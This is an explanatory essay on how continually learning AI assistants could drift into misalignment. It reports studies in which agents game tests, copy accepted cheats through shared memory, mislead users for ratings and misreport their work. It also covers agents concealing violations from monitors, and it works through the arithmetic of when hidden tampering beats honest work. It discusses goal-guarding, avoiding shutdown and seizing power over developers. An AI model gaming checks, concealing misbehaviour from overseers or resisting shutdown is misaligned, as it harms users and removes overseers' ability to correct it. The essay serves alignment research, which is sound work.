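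Real users exposed the problem with version 12 because they liked it less. They couldn't have exposed a version that held their attention in ways they would later regret, because Meta would have counted that attention as success. The team did separately monitor safety, tone and needless refusals, though.

Repeated training can also narrow the range of behaviour people can choose from. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training with human and simulated users, describes a cycle in which training amplifies whichever features predict approval. Other features then become rarer in the next round's data, so users have fewer chances to show that they would have preferred them.

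### Harm without manipulation

People often can't tell whether a task has succeeded, so their ratings reward the appearance of success. In a marketplace experiment, *RLHS* (2025) found that training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied while the real value they received fell, eventually below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet, such as 8K resolution. It became more truthful when the rater saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating. Hindsight helps here because it reveals whether the product met the customer's requirements. As Bob's case showed, it doesn't protect against a system that has changed what the person wants.

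A model can also get worse when it is trained on mistaken praise, without learning to deceive anyone. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's work that users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service simulation, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. A separate program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures.

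After 30 days, the larger of the two models completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Part of that decline had other causes, since the same model fell to 13% when it trained only on real successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The clearest gap was in airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on real successes and 2% after training on customers' thanks.

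In some training methods, feedback can do damage even when the model has nothing to gain from it. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained a model to give, without seeing a user's comment, the response it would have given after seeing it. Each new version became the teacher for the next. Although the simulated users praised the model for refusing harmful requests, its compliance with such requests on a standard test rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

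That training did not reward compliance, and the users had not asked for it. So a product that behaves worse after learning from its users may have learned to exploit them, but it may also have learned from their honest mistakes or drifted because of the training method. To tell these apart, developers would need to check whether the bad behaviour raises ratings and whether it appears mainly with the users who reward it. Both were true in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

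### Months with the same user

A model can learn for a long time without learning to plan far ahead. Kongsilp ran some of the models for a simulated year in an online shop, but judged each purchase separately, so the planning horizon was one purchase. The simulated shopper's reactions depended only on the outcome of that purchase, so the models had nothing to gain by influencing later reactions. The models that judged their own work with help from the shopper's comments improved for about a week, but errors accumulated, and by the end of the year these models were almost useless.

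The other cases also have short horizons.

| System | Source of feedback | How far ahead training gave credit |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' chatbots | Simulated users | One or two replies |
| Composer | Programmers | Usually within an hour |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users, among other signals | One reply |
| Meta's characters | Annotators and users | One reply, though trials of new versions lasted a week |

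These cases show that models learn to exploit badly designed feedback rules, to please people at the expense of those people's interests and, in simulation, to target the people who are easiest to please. In none of them did a system accept worse ratings at first to gain control over its ratings months later. The training procedures gave the models almost no opportunity to learn this, so its absence is weak evidence about whether training over a longer horizon would produce it.

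Williams and colleagues call what they found *feedback gaming* rather than "tampering", because their chatbots exploited weaknesses that users already had and didn't lastingly change what those users would reward. When they extended the horizon to as many as ten turns, harmful behaviour increased no further than with one or two. They blamed their method for this, because training was so unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long tasks improve.

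Those methods are improving. *No Reset* (2026) trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on sequences of six tasks within one continuous session. The session begins with a long record of earlier work, and the reward for each task includes the average score on the tasks that follow. This deliberately extends the incentivized episode, so an action in the first task can earn credit in the sixth. The scores depend on whether the agent completes its tasks, so the model gains nothing by making someone judge it more generously. If a company replaced those scores with user ratings, the same procedure would reward the model for doing so.

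*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an agent that works with the same simulated user over several sessions and keeps notes on that user's preferences. The reward depends on how completely and accurately the notes record what the user revealed in the session just finished. It therefore rewards good note-taking more than future approval, which is a sensible design for an assistant with a memory.

No published experiment appears to have tested the dangerous combination, in which a language model is trained for months on its users' approval and gets credit for later ratings from people whose standards can change. Such an experiment would also need a comparison group using a frozen model. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought advice from language models every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated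 use, whether or not the model adapted to them. If users of a continually learning assistant became more lenient over six months, part of that change might have happened with a frozen one.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that current reinforcement learning for language models uses only people's immediate preferences. It proposes tracking long-term effects, such as the loss of skills, and using the results in training as rewards or limits. Limits based on these measurements could stop a system from gradually harming its users, but using the measurements as rewards would raise the same problem as rewarding long-term satisfaction.

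## Memory and shared records as a second training signal

Retraining is not the only way for ratings to change what an assistant does. An assistant with frozen weights can also learn from them if it keeps notes. Its next action $a$ then depends on its weights $\theta$, its current state $s$ and its memory $m$, and the memory changes after each job:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

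Here $\tau$ is a record of what the assistant did and $r$ is the rating it received. If the assistant saves its ratings and looks up what worked before, highly rated actions become more frequent, as they do in reinforcement learning.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that stored past cases with their ratings. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

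That result came from one scenario with one model. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, giving a harmful action a history of good ratings. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and no model chose it without the memories. This shows that models follow such records, but it doesn't show how often the records would arise.

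### One shortcut, many copies

Suppose a company runs many copies of the office assistant to process expense claims, and the copies share one file of tips. Every claim needs a receipt, but the checking program only checks that the receipt box isn't empty. One copy has a claim with no receipt, types "receipt seen", and the program accepts it. The copy saves a tip: "Missing receipt: entering 'receipt seen' gets the claim accepted." The next day another copy follows the tip and adds that it worked again. Later a copy tidies the file and shortens the entries to "Standard procedure for missing receipts: enter 'receipt seen'." No weights have changed, and copies that read the final version may not realise that the procedure evades the receipt requirement.

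Sharing notes also makes shortcuts easier to find. Pope objected that training can't reinforce something the agent never tries, but when copies share notes, only one of them has to try it. In the 50-step break-in, copies that recorded each successful step and continued from there would need about 500 tries instead of $10^{50}$. They would have to recognise partial progress, because the early steps earn no reward. But a copy can record anything it considers useful, even if it wasn't rewarded.

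Agents do rewrite their notes in the way the example supposes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users pressed a doubtful claim on agents built from sixteen models. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept any notes and asked neutral questions in a new chat. One user insisted that discarding belongings is never right. The agent saved this as a preference, and when later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, it advised them to catalogue everything. In 39% of runs, agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25% they omitted its source.

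Later answers relied on the claim in 68% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 36% of runs where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already more likely to rely on. But among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28 points.

### The accepted-shortcut experiment

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when coding agents can see each other's accepted work. It reports 17 experiments, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

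When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a file showing the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not assigned to the two groups. A file contained only honest work when no teammate had cheated, which may have happened more often on problems where cheating was harder or less tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the file contained, and one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect is still large, but the starting rate is much higher than in the earlier figures.

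Much of that starting rate seems to come from telling agents, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. So telling an agent how its work is scored can be enough to produce the first shortcut, which then spreads through the shared file.

| What the GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
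|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

Agents copied the same code less often when the file no longer labeled it as accepted. But a rejected cheat is still a working example, and many agents copied it. This is a problem for any system that stores failures alongside successes so that later copies of an agent can learn from both.

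Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Sharing work therefore doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the condition closest to a memory file, most of the effect disappeared and the figures were 39% and 32%. This may be because each cheat was specific to one faulty test, so there was little to pass on. A trick that works on every claim, like "receipt seen", could be passed on in a single line.

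### Shortcuts that outlast their source

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on documents about weaknesses in a testing program and then rewarded them for passing its tests. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned to submit an extra file that makes failed tests show up as passes, a trick that works on every task.

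They then paired this model with others that had no such training. In each of 12 rounds, both models attempted a new task separately, and their code and test results went into a shared memory. Claude Opus 4.7 used a hack in 29% of its submissions, the open model Qwen3-235B in 16%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Several small models never used one either, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce it.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a shortcut keeps spreading after its source has gone. Imagine a chain of coders, each of whom sees $k$ submissions that passed the tests, all written by the previous coder. Let $x_t$ be the share of passing submissions that are hacks at step $t$. When hacks are rare, the chance that a coder sees one is about $k x_t$. If the coder copies a single hack with probability $q$, and otherwise solves a task honestly with probability $u$, then

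$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{kq}{u}\, x_t$$

The shortcut spreads if $kq/u$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples ($k = 5$) and a 10% chance of copying ($q = 0.1$), the ratio is 0.63 when the coder solves 80% of tasks honestly ($u = 0.8$), but 1.25 when it solves only 40%. The shortcut spreads more easily on hard tasks because they produce fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

On hard tasks, one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro coders used the hack more and more. They also added comments justifying it, which became more persuasive from one coder to the next, although nobody had trained the later coders to justify the hack. When Hu and colleagues used the sixth coder in that chain as a source, Qwen3-235B hacked in 61% of its shared-memory submissions, compared with 20% when the source was the small model that had started the chain.

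### From shortcuts to goals

The receipt tip changes the assistant's behavior but not necessarily its goals. Goals could also change after release, in at least three ways.

Before release, developers choose a model's training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour. When a product keeps learning after release, its tasks come from users, and nobody has checked what those tasks reward. People can also change in response to what their work rewards, as when someone paid by the hour becomes less honest about how they spend their time.

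An assistant might also change its goals by reflecting on them. If its job is to keep clients satisfied, it may reason about why that matters and settle on a simpler, broader principle that covers all its instructions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this "value systematization" and gives the example of moving from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. An assistant that keeps notes can save such conclusions, which would otherwise be lost when the conversation ends.

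Finally, a goal that one copy has adopted might spread to the others through shared notes or weight updates. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that the goals most likely to spread are those that favour long-term influence. Unlike a copy that cares only about today's task, a copy that wants lasting influence has a reason to change what later copies want, because copies that share its goal would work towards it. Even if goals that favour long-term influence rarely arise, they could end up over-represented in the memory.

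Mallen imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it doesn't act on this in any important way, but occasionally it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. Over time the concern might grow strong enough to motivate taking power over the developer. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says nobody has seen a clear example.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that selection among written notes would favour long-term goals such as gaining power. The commenter argues that this selection is weaker than reinforcement learning, and that notes that help quickly should outcompete notes that take longer to help, since a six-month test of a note's usefulness allows few rounds of selection. Sloppy work and reward hacks should therefore spread before any desire for power. The reply was that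 work done after release isn't deleted as it is in training, so an assistant on a long project has a natural reason to make sure that later copies continue it.

So far the evidence fits the commenter's prediction better. The refund rule and the copied test hacks are shortcuts, and no experiment has shown an assistant acquiring a long-term goal through its own reflection and passing it on.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately spread goals between agents, using an automated search to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. The agents met in pairs. After each meeting, they lost the conversation but kept their files, including one that is added to an agent's instructions each time it starts. Some ideologies survived a chain of ten meetings. In other chains, the message kept spreading but lost its original content, as when one about American dominance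 became a reminder that the agents depended on Linux.

This supports part of Mallen's argument, because instructions to pass something on can persist after the ideas they came with are lost. But it suggests that dangerous content may be hard to preserve, since agents often softened the message when paraphrasing it. Harmful messages spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

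The closest thing to a real case may be a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on X. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats this as a character trait that spread after release through online posts. The episode shows that public text can act as a shared memory, but not that Grok was trying to influence later copies.

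### Text memory and weight updates

Text is easier to inspect than a network's weights, because the company can search the tips file for "receipt" but has no comparable way to search the weights. Reading the file may still not reveal the problem, because "standard procedure for missing receipts" looks like company policy once the record of where the note came from is gone. Models might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If developers store memories as numbers from inside the network, people can't simply read them.

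Changes stored as text are also easier to undo, but asking the agent to undo them is unreliable. Mao and colleagues tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. On questions in the same subject area, its answers relied on a false claim in 36% of runs. This fell to 34% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, and to 30% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note. After two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, so a company that wants a note gone should delete it directly. Instructing the agent to treat all its notes as unverified reduced reliance on false claims the most, to 28%, though it would presumably also make good notes less useful.

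If the damage is in the model's weights, the company can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it then loses everything the model has learned since. Further training may not repair the damage. When Shao and colleagues gave corrective training to a model that had become less safe by training on its own data, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before it trained on that data.

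The main disadvantage of text is that it is much easier to copy than a weight update, which normally works only in the same kind of network. Any capable model can read a note. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a trick learned by a small open model spread to models from other companies. An agent could also transfer what it had learned by copying its files to another machine, without stealing any weights.

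Stored text can also change behaviour faster than training can. Shao and colleagues' refund agent changed within ten rounds, while the models trained on their own data became less safe gradually, over 200 training steps. Tests scheduled to catch gradual decline could miss a harmful note until many copies of the agent had used it.

### What developers' risk reports cover

Redwood Research compared the safety documents that five developers published for their models. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not discuss misaligned goals spreading after release. Meta's report on Muse Spark did not discuss this either, though it assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model. Developers have since released newer models, so the comparison may be out of date.

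The exception was Anthropic's (2026) risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. One of Anthropic's main reasons for not worrying about spread was that the model wasn't good enough at carrying out long plans unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but pointed out that this reason will stop applying as models improve. It also criticised Anthropic for leaving the issue out of its overall assessment and implicitly assuming that the model's motivations would stay as they were at release.

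## When deceiving the overseer becomes the better strategy

Anthropic was reassured that its model could not carry out long plans unnoticed, and that inability also limits tampering. The office assistant gains little by breaking into the ratings program if engineers quickly repair it, so tampering often gives a system a reason to deceive the engineers as well.

### Five conditions

An *overseer* is the person or program that judges a system's behaviour and can correct it. Deceiving the overseer is the better strategy when five conditions are all met.

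1. Manipulation raises reward.
2. The overseer would correct the manipulation on seeing it.
3. Concealment makes detection less likely, at a cost the system can afford.
4. The system can model its overseer well enough to know what to conceal.
5. Enough future reward is at stake to repay the effort.

A system has no reason to hide behavior that its overseer wouldn't object to. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had nothing to gain by hiding its flattery from users who liked it. Concealment can also take too much time to be worthwhile. An assistant that spent half of each day hiding what it had done would fall behind on its drafts and get lower ratings.

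OpenAI defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This grader, or overseer, may be a reward model during training or a monitor after release. The model's beliefs can affect its behaviour even when they are wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, many of these agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking to defeat an expected check on their methods, but OpenAI's grader made no such check.

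Planning to conceal something from an overseer requires a model of the overseer, but a system can also acquire concealment as a habit, without such a model. If a monitor misses some forms of a misbehaviour, training reinforces those forms. This may be how Williams and colleagues' chatbot came to talk users out of booking once a filter was removing its false confirmations.

### Adding detection to the calculation

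The earlier break-even calculation compared honest work, at 0.6 points per step, with a break-in that takes 50 steps and earns nothing until it succeeds. Suppose engineers may discover the tampering at any step. If they do, they repair the program, and the assistant has to start the break-in again.

If the assistant tampers openly, it gives itself the full 1 point per step, but engineers catch it with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. If it instead leaves a few bad ratings in the log so that the record looks normal, it earns only 0.9 points per step, but the probability of detection falls to 0.005 per step, so the tampering lasts 200 steps on average.

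With $k$ steps of set-up, a reward of $g$ per step afterwards and a detection probability of $p$, each cycle lasts $k + 1/p$ steps and earns $g/p$. The long-run average is therefore

$$\frac{g/p}{k + 1/p} = \frac{g}{1 + kp}$$

| Strategy | Long-run average per step | Expected total in a 100-step episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 60 |
| Open tampering | 0.29 | 18 |
| Hidden tampering | 0.72 | 40 |

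The assistant gives up 30 points from honest work each time it breaks in. Open tampering then gains an extra 0.4 points per step for about 20 steps, or 8 points, so it is a net loss at any horizon. Hidden tampering gains an extra 0.3 points per step for about 200 steps, or 60 points. In a 100-step episode, even undetected tampering earns less than honest work. Hidden tampering starts to earn more than honest work in episodes of about 190 steps.

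More vigilant engineers could remove this incentive. If they doubled the chance of catching hidden tampering to 1% per step, such tampering would earn the same as honest work. But the assistant might then hide more carefully. If giving up another 0.1 points per step cut the chance of detection to 0.2%, the assistant would average 0.73. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden. Auditors can even catch a smaller share of violators as auditing increases.

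The calculation also assumes that engineers repair the program without penalising the assistant. A penalty of more than 30 points for each detection would make hidden tampering worse than honest work. If the assistant could cut the chance of detection to 0.05% without giving up any points, the penalty would have to exceed 570 points. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can still deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and penalties can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty and no rate of auditing will deter every type.

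### Training against an imperfect monitor

A continually learning system differs from the agent in this calculation because each penalty also changes its policy. Penalties meant to stop misbehavior may instead teach the system to misbehave where the monitor doesn't check.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (December 2026) analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more on average after the penalties, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles. Such an agent may understand the rules but not use them as evidence of what people want. Further training can then make it better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Separate alignment training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary tasks, since the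 agent can learn to respect the rules only during that training.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple model to derive exact conditions under which deception is the better strategy. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way, and success earns a reward of 1. Honest effort subtracts $e$ from the agent's payoff, cheating subtracts $k$, and concealment subtracts a further $c$. A monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with probability $d_K$, and the agent loses the reward if caught. The agent assigns probability $w$ to the task being impossible to do honestly, in which case honest work earns nothing.

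The table fills in the formulas with illustrative values: $e = 0.1$, $k = c = 0.05$, $d_O = 0.9$ and $d_K = 0.1$.

| Action | Expected payoff | Task surely possible | Task surely impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $(1-w)(1-e)$ | 0.90 | 0 |
| Open cheating | $1-d_O-k$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | $1-d_K-c-k$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can do. On impossible tasks, such as an office expense claim with no receipt, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. With these numbers, the agent switches to concealed cheating once it thinks there is more than an 11% chance the task is impossible. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to deter it on impossible tasks.

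To deter concealed cheating, a penalty on top of the lost reward would have to be more than eight times the reward for success, even if the monitor never flagged honest work. If it flagged honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty would be enough. Developers can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's reports, because those reports don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

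Removing the reward for cheating altogether, for example by repairing the flaw that makes cheating possible, works better in Hochberg's model. Concealed cheating then loses 0.1 points, so honest work is always better. Developers can also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. But with these numbers, an honest report would have to earn more than 0.8, which would give the agent an incentive to report difficult tasks as impossible, so developers would have to check some of the reports.

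A penalty may appear to work for some time before concealed cheating takes over. In Hochberg's model, the delay grows with the logarithm of how rare concealed cheating is at first. If it starts out a thousand times rarer than open cheating, the delay is only three times as long as if it starts out ten times rarer. Concealed cheating is therefore more likely to take over in a system that never stops learning than in one that trains for a few weeks. In simulations with policy-gradient learning, very rare concealed cheating didn't always spread before the run ended. In one simulated example, the monitor flagged about a tenth as many episodes after the penalty began. A second monitor, which was not used in training and was better at spotting concealment, continued to flag six times as many episodes as the first.

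Strong penalties look more promising in real training runs. Hochberg reanalysed data from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which trained coding models against deception detectors. He counted runs in which the model passed the tests it could see but scored more than 30 percentage points lower on the full set. This happened in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, 46 of 86 with the weakest penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also found that a strong penalty can produce honest policies when training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Weak penalties may not even lead models to conceal their hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models given light or infrequent penalties learned the hack and kept incurring the penalties.

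### What the penalty teaches

A model that stops lying when monitored may have learned not to lie, or only to avoid getting caught. The forum post *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that training will favour the second lesson, because the learner can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Cohen's example of the box and the camera is similar in that two explanations fit every past reward. Here, however, training can distinguish the two lessons, and it favours the wrong one, because a lie that escapes the monitor and earns reward strengthens the policy of avoiding detection.

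Alternatively, the model may reason that it isn't breaking a rule. An update strengthens both a rewarded action and the reasoning before it, even if no grader reads the reasoning, so arguments that permit the action can become more common. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found such motivated reasoning in models that were trained with rewards for breaking rules in their instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extended this to models that had learned the rules in earlier training. When reinforcement learning taught these models to answer harmful requests, they still remembered the rules but interpreted them too narrowly to apply. For example, one model reasoned that a request was about crime but not violence. A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such excuses as well as for plans to deceive.

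### Hiding before there is anything to hide

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent may have a reason to deceive long before it can tamper with its reward. They compare the agent to a bear cub trained to perform tricks for fish. The training works while the cub is small, but a grown bear can take the fish out of the trainer's hands.

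An AI that understands reinforcement learning might realise that it could write the maximum reward directly into the computer's memory, whether or not it did what people asked. People would probably switch it off if they noticed, so it would first need enough power to stop them. Until then, it would have a reason to hide its intentions and avoid shutdown. It might even do its job well only to avoid attracting attention.

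The strength of this reason depends on how much future reward the agent expects. Suppose the assistant sees a 1% chance of eventually raising its reward from 0.6 to 1 per step, provided nobody becomes suspicious first. If the higher reward would last 1,000 steps, that chance is worth 4 points. If it would last a million steps, the chance is worth 4,000 points, and the assistant would give up a lot of present reward to protect it. On a continuing task, an agent that wants reward would avoid shutdown even if it had no chance of tampering, since it would lose 0.6 points on every later step.

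If this argument is right, an agent's good behaviour before it can tamper is weak evidence that it will behave well once it can. But the argument depends on the agent wanting reward as a bear wants fish, and a neural network, unlike the bear, doesn't want its reward before training. Bengio and colleagues call tampering the correct way to generalise from past rewards, but that is true only if the agent's goal is already to maximise reward. Turner's objection that training can reinforce good work without making the agent want reward also applies here.

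### Reward for one episode or for many

Even a model that seeks reward may not seek it over a long enough period to make such patience worthwhile. An *on-episode reward seeker* aims only at reward for its current episode, while a *beyond-episode reward seeker* aims at reward over many episodes or for all copies of itself.

In 100-step episodes, an on-episode reward seeker would leave the ratings program alone, because neither kind of tampering would increase its total reward within the episode. It might still lie about today's draft to get a better rating today. But it loses nothing if the company withdraws it next week, so it has no reason to behave well in a test to stay in use. Developers therefore have a fair chance of discovering its goal. A beyond-episode reward seeker does have a reason to behave well in tests to stay in use, and it might also cooperate with other copies or wait for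 a better opportunity.

In a 2026 forum post, Anders suggests that models may start out caring about more than one episode. The text they learn from usually describes an AI such as Claude as a single entity rather than thousands of separate conversations, and developers train for a consistent character. A model that begins to want reward may therefore want it for every copy of itself.

Whether later training changes this depends on whether episodes affect one another. If they are completely separate, a model can care about other episodes without losing reward, so training does not discourage it. Online training, which continues while the system is in use, is likely to connect them. Suppose several copies of the assistant write a report together, and each is rated on its own chapter. A copy that neglects its chapter to help the others gets a lower rating, and the update makes such help less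 likely. The same happens to a copy that uses an afternoon trying to win a manager's favor for the benefit of tomorrow's copy. In both cases the copy that acts loses reward and another benefits, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners learned to defect.

Rewarding a model separately for confessing any cheating creates a similar conflict. A beyond-episode reward seeker might keep quiet about a reward hack so that developers don't fix the flaw, but it would then score badly on the confession.

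Under this pressure, training may narrow the model's aim to its current episode, or the model may keep its wider aim and learn not to act on it during training. The second result is *goal-guarding*, which means behaving in the way training rewards to keep one's current goals from changing. The overseer can't tell which has happened from ratings alone, because in both cases the assistant stops helping other copies and writes its own chapter.

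Anders gives several reasons to expect the first result more often. Because the two motives differ only in scope, a small change to the weights may turn one into the other. Thinking about distant episodes also takes effort that earns no reward in the current one. Finally, a model that wants reward for all its copies can help another copy at almost any time, and whenever it does so at its own expense, training pushes against the motive. A model that wants to make paperclips, by contrast, knows that it can't make any during training, so it can wait.

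Other considerations favour goal-guarding. A reward seeker already pays close attention to how people judge it, so it has much of the knowledge it would need to protect its goals. Developers' choice between checkpoints, and the spread of motives through shared notes, may also favour it.

Anders tentatively estimates that a reward seeker in the near future has a 55% chance of being the on-episode kind, a 20% chance of being the beyond-episode kind without goal-guarding, and a 25% chance of being the beyond-episode kind with it. These figures are one person's judgement and don't show how many models seek reward at all. The experimental evidence on that is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found an effect in one model that the pseudonymous writer vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3.

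The estimates also depend on how developers assign credit. Online training discourages long-range motives when developers score each copy on its own short episode. If they instead reward today's copy for next month's ratings, or keep whichever version has the best ratings over several weeks, those motives may raise reward, and the AI would have much less reason to hide them from training.

### Doubts about goal-guarding

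Carlsmith divides the usual argument for goal-guarding into three claims.

- A model with a long-term goal will usually want future models to share that goal.
- If the model behaves as training rewards, its goal will survive in a form it still cares about.
- Once training is over, the goal will have enough influence to make the wait worthwhile.

He finds the first claim plausible but has doubts about the second. In the second claim's strongest form, which he calls the *crystallization hypothesis*, a model's goals stop changing once it starts trying to do what training rewards. The idea is that training then only needs to make the model better at what it is already trying to do.

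Carlsmith tests this idea by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to good stacking, and at the end a trillionaire donates billions to good causes. The altruist might come out with the same values and a great talent for stacking bricks, or might equally come out loving well-stacked bricks and no longer caring about good causes. Crystallization requires goals and skills to be separate parts of the mind, so that training can change the skills without changing the goals. If habits, tastes and attention belong to both, changing the skills will change the goals too.

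Carlsmith credits another difficulty to Katja Grace. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to behave well during training, so training puts no pressure on the model to keep the particular goal it started with. A model that behaves well in order to make paperclips later could turn into one that does so in order to make staples, with no loss of reward. If the first model foresaw this, it might see no point in behaving well.

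But goal-guarding can be worthwhile even if it is imperfect. A model might accept some change to its goals, much as people accept that their values will shift as they get older. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights activist who works for decades at a factory farm to earn money for the cause, again with a machine adjusting their brain. The activist might become hardened to the suffering nearby but still donate the money. If resistance would fail and lead to even larger changes, behaving well may also be the best way for a model to preserve any part of its goals.

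A model might instead try to protect its goal from training by arranging its own workings so that it performs badly whenever the goal changes. Carlsmith expects this to be very hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, partly because training could remove the arrangement.

Continual learning gives an AI less reason, in one respect, to fake good behavior during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. A company's assistant that learns from its users for years can't hold out until training ends, and every update is another chance for its goals to change. But it also doesn't need to wait for release, since it already has access to the company's email, files and staff. If a good opportunity to act on its goals comes in the first month, they only have to survive until then.

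## Evidence that trained models pursue the grader and hide it

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the job, so researchers have to make the two goals conflict to tell them apart. The simplest way is to tell the model in its instructions that the grader will reward something the user doesn't want, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model given such a choice reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

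### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoided this problem by changing models' beliefs through training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

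Both copies then wrote code. For a given feature of the code, let $p_G$ be the share of solutions that have it in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and $p_D$ the share in the copy that believes the developer wants it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines the gap between the copies as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

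Each term is the logarithm of the odds that a solution has the feature. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The measure uses log-odds because a feature that already appears in 98% of solutions can rise by at most two percentage points.

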